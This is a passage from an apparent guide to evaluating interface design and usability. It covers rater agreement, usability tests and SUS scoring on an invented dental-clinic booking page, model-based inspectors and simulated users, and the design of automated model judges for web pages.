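Goree, Domingo and Crandall (2025), in *Human-Centered Evaluation of Aesthetic Quality Assessment Models Using a Smartphone Camera Application*, cite a similar figure for photographs, where up to 30% of a benchmark's rankings may conflict with a given user's taste. They built a camera app without a shutter button, in which one of four models decided which photos to keep. Twelve students walked around with it and then discussed which model they preferred. Three chose a model that labelled 70.8% of a benchmark's photos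 correctly, one chose the model that scored 74.0%, and four others liked both. The sample is tiny, and some students cared more about how often the app took a photo than about beauty. The study is better evidence that a benchmark can fail to measure what users want than that users' tastes differ.

#### Personalised models

If people's tastes differ, a model trained on one person's preferences should predict that person's choices better than a model trained on everyone's. Peng and colleagues tested this with UIClip, a model that scores screenshots of interfaces. Versions trained on 360 choices by one participant correctly predicted 60.2% of that participant's choices on new pairs. A version trained on all 20 participants' choices, with 20 times as much data, predicted 57.5%.

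The personalised models did better with far less data, but only by about three more correct predictions in 120. A model that always predicted the majority's choice would have been right nearly 70% of the time. The pooled model fell well short of that, so predicting the majority poorly hurt it more than ignoring individual taste did.

The system in Peng and colleagues' 2026 study needs only eight comparisons from each new user. It gives more weight to earlier participants who made similar choices. When the user asks for a new screen, the system generates several candidates, finds earlier pairs that look similar, and ranks the candidates by the weighted votes on those pairs. In a small test, twelve new users preferred the results to screens based on general design guidelines or on their own written preferences. The method would be impossible if the researchers had kept only the majority's choice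 for each pair, because it relies on each participant's choices.

#### Convergence and divergence

In *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) propose keeping information about both convergence, where professionals apply shared standards such as readable text, and divergence, where several judgements can be valid at once. They think developers should make models reliable where professionals converge and easy to steer where they diverge.

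Hopkins and colleagues had 28 evaluators judge AI-made images, videos, web pages and apps at three stages, from first ideas to final edits. The evaluators agreed more about whether an output followed the prompt than about whether it looked appealing. For advertising images, agreement (Kendall's *W*) rose from 0.345 at the first stage to 0.549 at the last, as comments turned to checkable matters such as typography. For landing pages, it fell from 0.484 to 0.333. The researchers say it fell because all the pages worked acceptably by then, so evaluators judged them by personal preference.

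That explanation is plausible, but agreement also falls when the artifacts become more alike. By the last stage, all four models' landing pages averaged between 3.9 and 4.4, with no statistically significant differences between models. The evaluators may have had opposite tastes or barely noticed a difference. The values of *W* also indicate less agreement than they seem to, because five evaluators ranking pages at random would average 0.2.

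Contra Labs ran the study and has the same commercial interest in it as in its design ranking. Contra employees also co-wrote *TASTE*, so the two studies aren't independent.

#### Telling them apart

A single agreement figure isn't enough to settle the dispute, because it can't distinguish raters with firm but opposing tastes from raters who choose at random. Suppose ten patients always prefer the lighter of two pages and ten always prefer the darker one. Two patients picked at random would agree 47% of the time. If all twenty chose by coin toss instead, two of them would agree 50% of the time. Alpha would be about zero in both cases.

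The clinic can tell two opposed groups from coin tossers by comparing patients two at a time. Two patients from the same group always agree and two from opposed groups never do, whereas any two coin tossers agree about half the time. The clinic can also show each patient a few of the same pairs again a week later, without showing the earlier answers. Frequent changes of mind suggest noise, while stable answers suggest taste. A patient may also misunderstand the question the same way twice, which is another reason to ask for an explanation.

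Zhu and colleagues recommend checking whether ratings contain any shared preference before using them to train a model. Their designers ranked four images for each prompt, and the researchers compared the rankings with what random raters would produce. They used three measures:

- how similar the designers' rankings were
- how large the majorities were
- how often the majority preferences formed a cycle

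On each of the nine criteria, at least two of the measures ruled out random rating, but agreement was modest, about the level found in datasets of preferences for sushi and films. Typography and spatial accuracy had about twice as much shared signal as colour harmony.

Raters can disagree because of both noise and taste, so the clinic should examine each criterion separately. If patients disagree about whether the selected day is easy to see, they may be using different phones or reading the question differently. Disagreement about whether dark green looks calm is more likely to come from taste, so clearer wording probably won't help.

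### What to report

If disagreement is mostly noise, the average rating is the best estimate of a page's quality. The clinic should report that average with its margin of error, its reliability and the number of raters. It should also improve any criterion with unusually low agreement.

If patients disagree mostly because their tastes differ, an average hides the main finding. A page that gets a 3 from all twenty patients has the same average as one that gets a 5 from ten and a 1 from the other ten. The clinic should publish the distribution of scores and check whether the patients who dislike a page have something in common, such as age. It should keep each patient's votes under an anonymous code, because nobody can recover individual preferences from a majority label.

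The clinic can still follow the majority, since it can put only one booking page online. But if 12 of 20 patients prefer page A, the clinic should report that split instead of writing that "patients prefer A". The 95% interval for the share of patients who prefer A runs from about 39% to 78%, so it is uncertain whether most patients prefer A.

### Customary cut-offs

Many researchers treat a kappa of 0.6 as the minimum for acceptable agreement. The number comes from a 1977 scale by Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who labelled kappas from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and acknowledged that their divisions were arbitrary. Klaus Krippendorff recommended a minimum alpha of 0.8, or 0.667 for tentative conclusions.

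The same raters can have a kappa close to 0.6 or far below it, depending on the pages they see. Suppose two raters each catch 80% of bad pages and wrongly fail 5% of good ones, and they err independently. If half the pages are bad, the raters agree on 79% of them and kappa is 0.58. If only 2% are bad, they agree on 90% and kappa is 0.18. The raters are equally skilled in both cases, so a grader who reports kappa should also report how many pages failed.

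The result also depends on whether the cut-off applies to one rater or to an average. In *AUV-Bench*, single designers fall below 0.6 on all eight qualities, while the average of three designers reaches it on seven. An average can be reliable even when people's tastes differ. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the combined vote of the 20 participants in *DesignPref* would have a reliability of about 0.87, though any two of them agree only 62% of the time.

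Ratings can be useful even if they fail every customary cut-off for agreement. Alpha for the rankings by Zhu and colleagues was about 0.19, yet a small model trained on them predicted 61.1% of choices between two images, compared with 50% for guessing. But raters can easily pass the cut-off on a question so narrow that the answer hardly matters.

A better standard for agreement depends on how the clinic will use the verdict. If one employee can reject a page, any two employees should nearly always agree on which pages to reject. If patients vote to choose a page, the clinic can tolerate much more disagreement between them, as long as enough of them vote to give a precise estimate of the share who prefer each page.

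## Testing the product with users

Most patients may vote for a page that some patients can't use to book an appointment. The clinic can only find out whether patients can book by watching them try.

ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), the standard also known as ISO 9241-11, divides usability into three parts:

| Part | Meaning | On the booking page |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | How accurately and completely users achieve their goals | Whether patients book the appointment they wanted |
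| Efficiency | The resources they use in relation to the results | Time and effort per booking |
| Satisfaction | How far their physical, cognitive and emotional responses meet their needs and expectations | How patients feel about the page afterwards |

All three depend on the context of use: the users and their goals, tasks, resources and surroundings. ISO therefore treats usability as an outcome of use rather than a property of the product. The booking page may be usable for a thirty-year-old at a desk but not for a seventy-year-old on a small phone in a noisy street. Test results apply only to people and conditions like those in the test.

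### Running a test on the booking page

The clinic can run its test like this:

1. Recruit the same mix of patients as for the ratings, but leave out staff and anyone who has already seen the page.
2. Have them use their own phones.
3. Give each patient a goal instead of instructions, for example: "You've had toothache since yesterday, and you work until four. Arrange for someone to look at it next week."
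4. Ask the patient to think aloud, saying what they are looking for and what they expect to happen.
5. Don't help. If the patient asks where to send the form, the moderator can ask, "Where would you look?" Any real hint turns the attempt into a failure, and so does passing a time limit set in advance.
6. Record the screen and the patient's voice. Note whether the right appointment reached the database, how long it took and what errors the patient made.
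7. Hand over a questionnaire before discussing the page.

The task in step 3 avoids the words "book" and "appointment" because they appear on the page. A task that contains part of the right label mainly tests whether people can match words. *What Would GPT Click* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) found that with such tasks, most people's clicks went to the element with that label.

Thinking aloud can show why a patient hesitates, but talking may slow the patient down. If the clinic cares about exact times, it can have the patient work silently and then ask for comments while replaying the recording.

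ISO prefers the term "use error" to "user error" because it doesn't blame the user. Failing to complete a task counts as a use error, but a page malfunction doesn't. The moderator should therefore log a tap on the wrong day separately from a tap on a button that doesn't respond.

Carefully prepared tests tend to find more problems. *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (Nielsen and Landauer, 1993) cites earlier research on thinking-aloud tests in which the quality of the procedure correlated at 0.76 with the number of problems found.

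Suppose five patients test the version with the darker button and the narrower calendar, with these invented results:

| Patient's age | Outcome | Time | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | Booked correctly | 1 min 30 s | 0 |
| 34 | Booked correctly | 1 min 50 s | 0 |
| 45 | Booked correctly | 2 min 20 s | 1 |
| 66 | Booked the wrong day | 3 min 30 s | 2 |
| 71 | Gave up | 6 min 10 s | 3 |

Three of the five users achieved their goal. The developer's database check would count four successes, because a booking for the wrong day is still a valid booking. The 71-year-old stopped at the cancellation policy and said, "I thought that was the end of the page."

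The three correct bookings took 1 minute 53 seconds on average, but that average excludes the people who struggled most. Dividing everyone's total time by the number of correct bookings gives 5 minutes 7 seconds, a measure closer to ISO's definition of efficiency.

### Scoring the System Usability Scale

To measure satisfaction, the clinic can use the System Usability Scale (SUS), a ten-item questionnaire that Brooke (1995) called "quick and dirty". Brooke's instructions, as quoted by the web developer Jens Oliver Meiert, are to give people the questionnaire after they have used the system but before any discussion, and to ask for their immediate responses.

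Each item is a statement that people answer from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Odd-numbered statements are positive and contribute the answer minus 1, while even-numbered statements are negative and contribute 5 minus the answer. The table shortens the statements and shows invented answers for the 45-year-old.

| Statement | Answer | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1. I would like to use it often | 3 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
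| 2. It is needlessly complex | 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| 3. It is easy to use | 4 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| 4. I would need technical help | 1 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| 5. Its functions fit together well | 4 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| 6. It is too inconsistent | 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| 7. Most people would learn it fast | 4 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| 8. It is cumbersome | 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| 9. I felt confident using it | 3 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| 10. I had a lot to learn first | 1 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
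| Total | | 30 |

Multiplying the total by 2.5 gives a score of 75 on a scale from 0 to 100, which isn't a percentage. *Avenir-UX* (Tan, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a grading scale based on 446 studies, where 75 is a B and falls between the 70th and 79th percentiles. A score of 68 is about average. The clinic should grade the average of all its patients' scores, because one person's score is weak evidence of how usable the page is.

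Mixing positive and negative statements makes people think about each answer, according to a US government guide, *System Usability Scale (SUS)* (2014). It also limits how much people who agree with everything can skew the results. Someone who answers 5 to all ten statements gets 4 points for each of the five positive ones and none for the negative ones. The total of 20 is multiplied by 2.5, giving a score of 50 out of 100.

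The first statement is poorly suited to a clinic, since few people want to book dental treatment often. If the 45-year-old had answered 1 instead of 3, the score would have dropped to 70 with no change to the page. The guide says that small wording changes don't affect the results, so the clinic could ask whether patients would use the page to book their next appointment.

George Mason University's *System Usability Scale (SUS)* (2025) notes that Brooke's original paper reported no test of the scale's reliability or validity. Tan and colleagues cite later research that found the scale reliable. But the agent can't tell from a score of 75 what to fix, so the recordings are more useful for revising the page.

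### How many participants find the problems

Suppose each participant has a probability *p* of revealing a given problem. One participant misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent participants all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them reveals it is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Participants | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.31 | *p* = 0.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 31% | 58% |
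| 5 | 41% | 84% | 99% |
| 10 | 65% | 98% | Over 99% |
| 15 | 79% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The popular rule that five users are enough comes from the middle column. Nielsen and Landauer fitted the formula to 11 studies, five user tests and six inspections by evaluators, and got an average *p* of 0.31. But the values ranged from 0.12 to 0.58. The lowest was for a set of office programs, where 15 participants revealed 145 problems, 76 of which occurred for only one participant each. At *p* = 0.12, five participants would find 47% of the problems.

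Nielsen and Landauer estimated that the best number of test users was 7 for a small project and 15 for a medium-large one, so they didn't recommend five for every project either. They based these estimates on the cost of testing and the value of the problems found.

An average *p* also hides differences between problems. Suppose half the problems on a page have a *p* of 0.6 and the other half have a *p* of 0.02. The average is still 0.31, but five participants would find 99% of the common problems and 10% of the rare ones, or about 54% overall. MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* therefore limits the claim to problems that affect at least 31% of users, given the same tasks and the same kind of users.

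The clinic can estimate *p* from its own test. If *F*₁ is the average number of problems that one patient reveals and *F*₂ is the average number that a pair reveals, then

*p* = 2 − *F*₂ / *F*₁ and total problems = *F*₁ / *p*

If, on average, one patient reveals 4 problems and two together reveal 7 distinct problems, *p* is 2 − 7/4 = 0.25 and the page has about 16 problems. Five patients would find about 12 of them. These estimates are rough. In Nielsen and Landauer's data, the standard deviation of the estimated total was 21% of the observed number of problems with four participants and 11% with five.

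When an agent does the repairs, several small tests make more sense than one large one. If the clinic can recruit 15 patients, it can test the product with five, have the agent fix the problems they found, and test the new version with the next five. Later patients may reach problems that earlier ones never got to. The 71-year-old, for instance, gave up before seeing the confirmation message.

### Finding problems and estimating success

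A small test can find problems but can't measure how many people will succeed. Suppose the agent moves the button above the cancellation policy and fills the selected day with solid colour. Five new patients try the page, and all five book correctly.

The observed success rate is 100%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 100%. If only 48% of patients could use the page, five successes in a row would have a probability of 0.48⁵, or about 2.5%, which is the usual cut-off for the lower end of such an interval. If 80% could use it, five successes in a row would happen about a third of the time. To show that at least 90% of patients can book, the clinic would need about 35 successes in a row.

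By contrast, one failure can be enough to justify a repair. When the 71-year-old mistook the cancellation policy for the end of the page, the clinic didn't need to know whether 10% or 40% of patients would do the same, because moving a button takes little work.

### Different observers find different problems

Nielsen and Landauer point out that a usability test finds a problem only if a participant runs into it and the observer notices. But people who apply the same method to the same interface can report markedly different problems. Morten Hertzum and Niels Ebbe Jacobsen studied this evaluator effect, and Kong and Cao (2026) summarize the finding in *From Subjective Judgments to Auditable Standards*.

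The effect is large even among specialists. In *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation*, Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh (2025) had five experienced practitioners inspect screenshots of a language-learning app. Each found 19.4 real problems on average, and together they found 71 different ones. Their lists had 97 entries in total, 26 more than the number of different problems, so at most 26 problems were on more than one list and at least 45 were found by only one person.

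The clinic should therefore have two people watch the recordings separately and then combine their lists of problems. They can agree in advance on what counts as a problem, such as a wrong tap, a pause longer than ten seconds, or a remark that shows the patient misunderstood the page. The number of patients who had each problem helps the clinic decide what to fix first.

### Performance, ratings and looks

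The 66-year-old who booked the wrong day may have left the test pleased with the page. If so, a questionnaire would have recorded satisfaction, and only the database would have shown the wrong booking. Kong and Cao cite a meta-analysis that found generally weak associations among effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction, so a good result on one isn't enough to infer good results on the others.

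Some studies report much closer links. Tan and colleagues cite research on the Single Ease Question, which asks people to rate a task from 1 (very difficult) to 7 (very easy). The ratings correlated at −0.90 with completion time and −0.84 with error rates. Averaging the results for each task removes the differences between people, so correlations between task averages can be much higher than correlations between individuals. This may explain part of the gap. The clinic could use a question like this to learn that choosing a day is harder than entering a name, but it's a poor way to find out whether a particular patient succeeded.

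Looks are one reason why ratings don't always match performance. Kong and Cao note that an interface's appearance can shape how usable people think it is before they have used it. They trace the idea to research by Noam Tractinsky and colleagues on whether "what is beautiful is usable". A correlation between ratings of beauty and usability doesn't prove that looks influence perceived usability, because people may also come to like the look of a page that worked well for them.

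Sonderegger and Sauer's experiment avoids this problem because its two phones worked identically. The attractive phone's higher usability ratings therefore support the claim, but the evidence on performance is mixed. The ratings in Romero and colleagues' study also suggest a limit, since a design can seem easy to use without seeming inventive.

The clinic can check this on its own page by testing two versions that differ only in colours and fonts. If patients give one version a higher SUS score but book equally well on both, the higher score probably comes from that version's looks.

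### Models that inspect a page

AI models could replace the experts who inspect an interface for faults, the users who test it, or both. An expert can report that a thin outline is a weak way to mark the selected day without knowing how many patients will book the wrong day. A simulated user, however, has to reproduce what real patients would do, including their mistakes.

Zhong and colleagues tested GPT-4 on heuristic evaluation, in which an evaluator compares an interface with general principles, such as keeping users informed about what the system is doing, and lists the violations. GPT-4 evaluated screenshots of four tasks in each of two apps, one for renting homes and one for learning languages. Ten freelance experts did the same, five for each app. The researchers combined these findings with those of five trained research assistants, removed duplicates and judged which problems were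 real.

GPT-4 found 73% of the real problems in the rental app and 77% in the language app. A single expert found 18% and 17% on average, and five experts together found 57% and 63%. Adding up the two apps shows where the model was weaker:

| | GPT-4 | Five experts per app, together |
|---|---|---|
| Real problems found, out of 246 | 184 | 147 |
| False problems reported | 95 | 9 |
| Most severe problems found, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |
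| Problems across several screens found, out of 13 | 6 | 11 |

About a third of GPT-4's reports were false. Some were about the phone's own Wi-Fi icon, which wasn't part of the app. The prompt probably encouraged false reports by asking for at least two problems under each of the ten principles, even if there were fewer.

The list of real problems also included GPT-4's own accepted findings, which favours an evaluator that reports many problems. The study shows that a model can produce a longer list of plausible faults than an expert paid $30. No users took part, so it can't show which of the 246 problems would have stopped anyone.

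A model's inspections can be repeatable without being right. Over three months, GPT-4 still reported about 94% of the issues it had reported the first time, including false ones. In *Catching UX Flaws in Code* (2025), GPT-4o inspected source code in separate sessions and gave the same judgment on whether a flaw existed in 82% to 85% of cases, with a kappa of about 0.5.

*UXBench* (2026) uses a more practical test, giving each model's report to the same repair agent and measuring whether the interface improves. A false alarm about a Wi-Fi icon, for example, would bring no benefit, however convincing it sounded.

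For the clinic, a model inspector makes sense as a low-effort first check on every draft. The developer can discard the false alarms in a few minutes and reserve the patients' time for finding faults that nobody could see in a screenshot.

### Models that stand in for users

Kuric and colleagues tested models as users in first-click tests, which are much simpler than full usability tests. People see a picture of a page and show where they would click first to complete a task. The researchers took twelve such tests from real design projects, with 3,431 participants and 45 tasks. They gave GPT-4.1 the same pictures and tasks, a description of the participants and a list of places to click, and asked it to predict how many people would choose each place.

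GPT-4.1's predicted clicks differed significantly from people's real clicks in 53% of the tasks. In 71% of the tasks, the place it predicted would get the most clicks was also the one people clicked most. People's clicks covered nine places per task on average, while the predicted clicks covered about five.

The model usually predicted that most clicks would go to one element whose label was related to the task. It left out many of people's mistakes, such as choosing a label that sounded right but meant something else. Suppose a fifth of the clinic's patients first tap a banner about emergency care because they have toothache. A model that predicts nearly everyone will tap "Choose a treatment" would identify the most popular choice correctly but miss how many patients tap the wrong element.

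The obvious improvements barely helped:

- Describing the participants in detail made no significant difference to the clicks, compared with giving no description.
- Simulating participants one at a time made the match worse. The clicks differed significantly from people's in 96% of tasks, and nearly all the simulated people chose the same place.
- GPT-5.2 with reasoning spread its clicks more widely but didn't match people's choices significantly better.

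All three researchers work for UXtweak, a company that sells tools for research with human participants, so they have an interest in the result. They tested only OpenAI models, and newer ones have since come out. Two groups of real people wouldn't click identically either, so the mismatch would be easier to judge if it were compared with the difference between two halves of the human sample. But the missing mistakes are a more serious flaw than the percentages, because the purpose of a usability test is to find the mistakes people make.

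These results are consistent with those of Zhong and colleagues, because a model can recognise a confusing label from what it has learned about design without being able to predict how many people the label will confuse.

In other comparisons too, how well a model matches people depends on what it has to reproduce. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) compared people and an agent on 84 tasks in text-based interfaces. Tasks that took people more effort also tended to take the agent more, but people spent 42.4% of their input on moving around the interface, while the agent spent only 14.2%. People also deleted far more of what they typed. An agent like this could help the clinic tell which of two forms takes more work, but its path through a form would be a poor guide to a patient's.

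*Synthetic TLX* (Kuo, Morris and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' forecasts of workload with ratings by 162 people who wrote emails, shopped on a website or talked to an agent. The forecasts came closest to people's ratings when the agent took on a persona and carried out the task itself. Even then, people and agents responded to different sources of workload, such as the task's own difficulty or burdens added to it.

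Results can vary widely even within one simple product. *AppLooper* (2026) describes a test of SimUser, a system that simulates app users, on a smartwatch interface. The similarity between the problems it identified and those identified by real users ranged from 35.7% to 100%, depending on the user group and the type of problem.

Simulated opinions are even less trustworthy. In the study by Kuric and colleagues, the model's ratings clustered near the top of the scale regardless of the question, while people's ratings varied by question. Some simulated participants complained about loading speed, although they had seen only a still image.

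There is reason for caution about agents that fill in usability questionnaires. Tan and colleagues' agent tried to check whether a campsite was available on Recreation.gov, a US government booking site. It rated the difficulty of each step and then completed the System Usability Scale (SUS), giving the site 55 out of 100, a D. Several low ratings came from controls that didn't respond to it. Without human participants for comparison, nobody can tell whether visitors have the same trouble or the agent was operating the page badly.

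### Training agents to assess usability

In *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces*, Gao, Reinecke and colleagues (2026) tried to train agents to judge how usable a website is. Their agents see only the screen and use a mouse and keyboard, as a person would. An agent explores a website for up to 50 steps, decides for itself which tasks matter, and then scores the site's usability from 0 to 100.

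Training needs examples of better and worse websites. A coding agent built 879 working imitations of popular sites, then made 1,707 damaged versions, each breaking a principle such as giving feedback or letting users undo an action. Three of the researchers inspected a sample of 47 sites without knowing which versions were damaged. All three judged the damaged version less usable for 75% of the sites, so some of the labels marking damaged versions as worse are doubtful.

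Nobody knows the true score of any site, so the training requires only a minimum gap between the scores of the original and damaged versions. In an invented example, an agent gives the original an average of 60 and the damaged version 58, and the required gap is 10. The midpoint is 59, so the targets become 64 and 54. Attempts with scores close to the target earn a higher reward, and the agent learns from the best attempt on each site.

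Seventeen people with design training or experience each compared 30 pairs of undamaged sites and judged which site in each pair was more usable, giving 510 judgements in total. Agreement was low on the pairs that several people judged, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.308. The two sites in a pair came from the same model and the same prompt, so they were probably hard to tell apart.

The best trained agent scored an AUC of 0.607 at distinguishing the sites that people preferred from those they rejected. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives about 0.5. On the deliberately damaged sites, the agent scored 0.632. It beat GPT-5-mini and Kimi K2.5, which scored only slightly above guessing or below it, but the study didn't include the strongest models of late 2026.

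The gains from training hardly carried over to real websites. The researchers checked 251 of the agents' criticisms and gave each 1 point if it was valid, 0.5 if it reflected a difficulty that only the agent had, and 0 if it was invented. Training raised the average from 0.44 to 0.62 on imitation sites, but only from 0.37 to 0.39 on real ones. On real sites, the agents sometimes reported login checks as usability faults.

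Another weakness of the human labels is that people spent about 55 seconds on each pair, clicked fewer than five times on average and had no set task. Their answers are informed impressions of usability, and looks may have influenced them. Records of whether people completed a task and how long they took would be closer to ISO's definition, but each record would require a session like those at the clinic.

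## Building a model judge

The clinic can ask patients to rate and test a few versions of the booking page, but not every draft an agent produces. A model judge can grade the rest. It needs four things:

- the brief
- evidence about the page, such as its code or screenshots
- the criteria, with a description of each score level
- instructions on how to score and how to format the answer

The judge returns a score and a reason for each criterion. For criterion 6, how easily a patient can see which day and time are selected, an invented verdict might read:

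> Score: 2. Monday is selected, but the only sign is a thin grey outline that looks much like the outline around today's date.

The reason lets the developer check the verdict against the screenshot. An ordinary program should then apply the clinic's weights and calculate the total, because models sometimes make arithmetic mistakes.

### Choosing the evidence

A judge can't reliably report a fault that doesn't show in its evidence. Richer evidence shows more faults but costs more and takes longer to collect and read:

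| Evidence | A fault it can show | A fault it can miss | Cost and delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A day button with no action attached | Text that overlaps once the browser renders it | Lowest, with no browser needed |
| One screenshot | A submit button that is hard to see | A calendar that ignores taps | Low |
| Several screenshots over time | A selected day that looks no different after a tap | A flicker between two screenshots | Moderate |
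| Recording | A menu that jerks as it opens | Anything the script never tried | Higher, with many more images to read |
| Live use by the judge | A dead end after an unexpected message | Mistakes that patients make and models don't | Highest, with a model call for each action |

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ArtifactsBench*, used code and several screenshots. Their benchmark, from the Chinese company Tencent, has 1,825 tasks, including games, web apps and simulations. Its judge works like this:

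1. A program extracts the code from a model's answer and runs it in a browser window of 1024 by 768 pixels.
2. The program takes three screenshots: before, during and after a scripted interaction.
3. The judge receives the task, the model's full answer, the screenshots and a ten-item checklist for that task. A model drafts the checklists and people revise them.
4. The judge scores each item out of 10. Five items concern what appears on the screen, and five concern the code, such as whether it handles invalid input.

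The paper's discussion of limitations describes the timing differently, with screenshots taken at fixed intervals. On a booking page, these screenshots can show an animation, but they show the response to a tap only if something taps the page.

A judge also can't check every item from three still images. For example, the sample checklist calls for feedback within 100 milliseconds of a click, which a program could time exactly.

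To validate the judge, Zhang and colleagues had experienced front-end engineers score six models' answers to 280 tasks without knowing the judge's scores, and used the median as the human score. Each task gave 15 pairs of answers to compare, and the best judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, put 90.95% of the pairs in the same order as the engineers did. If the six models differed greatly in ability, many of those pairs were easy to order. The benchmark's ranking of models was also 94.4% consistent with WebDev Arena's, on a measure of how far each model's place differs between the two rankings.

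The researchers also varied the evidence. All three judges agreed with the engineers more often when they had several screenshots:

| Judge | Code and one screenshot | Code and several screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 68.08% | 71.34% |
| OpenAI's o4-mini | 76.25% | 79.41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.10% | 90.95% |

But Qwen2.5-VL-72B did slightly better still with no images at all, at 72.41%. Screenshots help only if the model can read them well.

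In a separate comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.06% with the code alone and 74.94% with the screenshots alone. Adding a written description of the screenshots to the code raised the score to 81.74%. These figures can't be combined with those in the table because the baselines differ, with Qwen2.5-VL-72B scoring 72.41% without images in one comparison and 61.80% in the other. All three judges are old by late 2026, and newer models may benefit more from images.

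Reading code as evidence is different from grading its quality. Zhang and colleagues think their judge sometimes disagrees with people because it also rewards strengths in the code. It ranked OpenAI's o3-mini slightly higher than human voters did, partly because the model's code was robust and easy to extend. Patients will never see the code, so the clinic's judge should read it to find out what the page does, but score only what patients experience.

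### One page or two

A judge can score one page at a time or choose the better of two. Single scores let the clinic set a minimum, such as a 3 on every criterion, and they take less work. To score four drafts, the judge reads four sets of evidence. Four drafts form six pairs, so comparing every pair means reading 12 sets, or 24 if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

Running the comparison in both orders protects against a judge's preference for one position. If the judge chooses whichever page it sees first both times, the result depends on the order, and the clinic should record a tie. The extra work makes sense for two good drafts with the same score, but not for every draft.

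The clinic can also choose between a rubric and a free verdict, in which the judge gives an overall assessment of the page. A free verdict can include a fault that nobody listed, but it may miss a listed requirement. Free verdicts were also more generous in the study by Dai and colleagues. The clinic can have its judge score the six criteria and then answer one open question about anything else that would trouble a patient.

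### The Qwen team's static judge

The Qwen team describes two judges for web pages in *The Verification Horizon*. The static judge reads the code and screenshots but doesn't operate the page. The team tested it on 671 tasks with checklists that averaged 25.9 items in six dimensions. The table adds an invented item for the booking page in each dimension:

| Dimension | Share of items | Item for the booking page |
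|---|---|---|
| Functional | 37.7% | A tap on a free day selects it |
| Content | 19.0% | Every treatment on the clinic's list appears |
| Visual | 13.3% | The colours are muted |
| Layout | 12.9% | The submit button comes directly after the form |
| User experience | 9.3% | An error message explains how to correct the phone number |
| Technical | 7.2% | The page loads without script errors |

An average checklist has nearly ten functional items but only three or four visual ones. If every item counted equally, a page could lose all its visual points and still score about 87%. A developer who cares about looks would need to give the visual items more weight.

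The judge gets up to three types of screenshot: the opening view, the full page, and the page with hidden content such as tabs expanded. It also gets any browser error messages. For each item, it writes out its reasoning and gives a score from 0 to 10.

Screenshots can't show most interactions, so the judge has instructions to check them in the code. This is hard when the result depends on what happens as the page runs. Suppose the agent's code attaches a click handler to every day in the calendar. The page then loads the free appointments and redraws the calendar with new day buttons that have no handler, so clicking them does nothing. A judge could easily give the calendar full marks, because the screenshot shows Monday preselected and clearly highlighted, and the code contains a handler for selecting a day.

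The clinic's booking script misses the fault too, because it writes the date straight into the form without tapping the calendar.

### Running the booking page through the interactive judge

The Qwen team's interactive judge can find this fault because it bases its verdict on a record of the page in use. On the booking page, it would work like this:

1. **Preparation.** A program loads the page and collects its accessibility tree (a structured list of its buttons, fields and labels), the state of the browser and the keys the page responds to. The system also writes a list of critical criteria and a list of details. One critical criterion is that a patient can choose a day, and one detail is that the chosen day stands out.
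2. **Planning.** A model writes the full list of actions in a single pass, choosing from a fixed set that includes clicking, scrolling, hovering, filling in a form and pressing a key.
3. **Execution.** Playwright carries out the actions in a real browser. It records the screen and saves a screenshot, changes to the page's structure and any browser messages after each action.
4. **Judging.** A model scores frames from the recording, together with the code, against the criteria.

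The resulting interaction trace might look like this (all invented):

| Planned action | What happens on the page |
|---|---|
| Click "Check-up" | The treatment lights up and a list of dentists appears |
| Click the first dentist | The dentist's name lights up |
| Click "Thursday" | Nothing changes, and Monday stays highlighted |
| Click "10:00" | The time lights up |
| Fill in the name and phone number | Both fields show the text |
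| Click "Request appointment" | A confirmation appears for Monday at 10:00 |

The page fails the critical criterion, and the agent gets a precise fault to repair. Before failing the page, the judge should confirm that Thursday had free appointments and that the click landed on the button, since Thursday would also stay unselected if it were fully booked or the click missed.

The team decided against letting the judge look at the page after every action and choose the next one, as a person would. Repeated model calls are expensive, and mistakes compound over a sequence of decisions, which makes the scores less stable. The team gives no figures for either problem, but if a judge chose a sensible action 95% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get through ten actions without a mistake only about 60% of the time. The judge's mistakes can also look like faults in the page, as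 may have happened when Tan and colleagues' agent gave low ratings to controls that didn't respond to it.

However, a fixed plan can't adapt. If choosing a dentist opens an unexpected message that covers the calendar, the remaining clicks may fail, leaving the judge with little evidence about the rest of the form. A system could allow one new plan after a failed action, which would take less computation than making a decision at every step.

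The plan also has to test the right things. When the team gave the planner the checklist, average ratings rose by about 15 points on an Elo-type scale for both models it tested, Claude Opus 4.7 and an unfinished version of Qwen3.7-Max. One likely reason is that the new plans tested working features that the old plans had missed. The gap between the two models stayed at about 34 points.

Sampling frames also loses some information. If the judge receives one frame every half second, a flicker that lasts a tenth of a second has a 20% chance of appearing in a frame. The Qwen team regards smooth animation, comfortable visual hierarchy and overall polish as open problems for automatic judges.

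### One judge or several

The same judge can give the same page different scores on different runs. The Qwen team measured this by repeating one stage of its interactive pipeline five times while keeping the earlier stages fixed. The table shows the standard deviation of each model's rating:

| What the team repeated | Claude Opus 4.7 | Qwen3.7-Max (unfinished) |
|---|---|---|
| Building the pages, then running and judging them | 10.4 | 2.8 |
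| Judging alone | 8.5 | 11.4 |
| Planning, running and judging | 5.0 | 10.4 |

The variation is small enough that scores can separate models 40 points apart, but two models 10 points apart could easily swap places. The standard deviations are rough because each comes from only five runs. Repeating more stages should add variation, yet Claude's standard deviation fell from 8.5 to 5.0 when the team repeated planning and running as well as judging.

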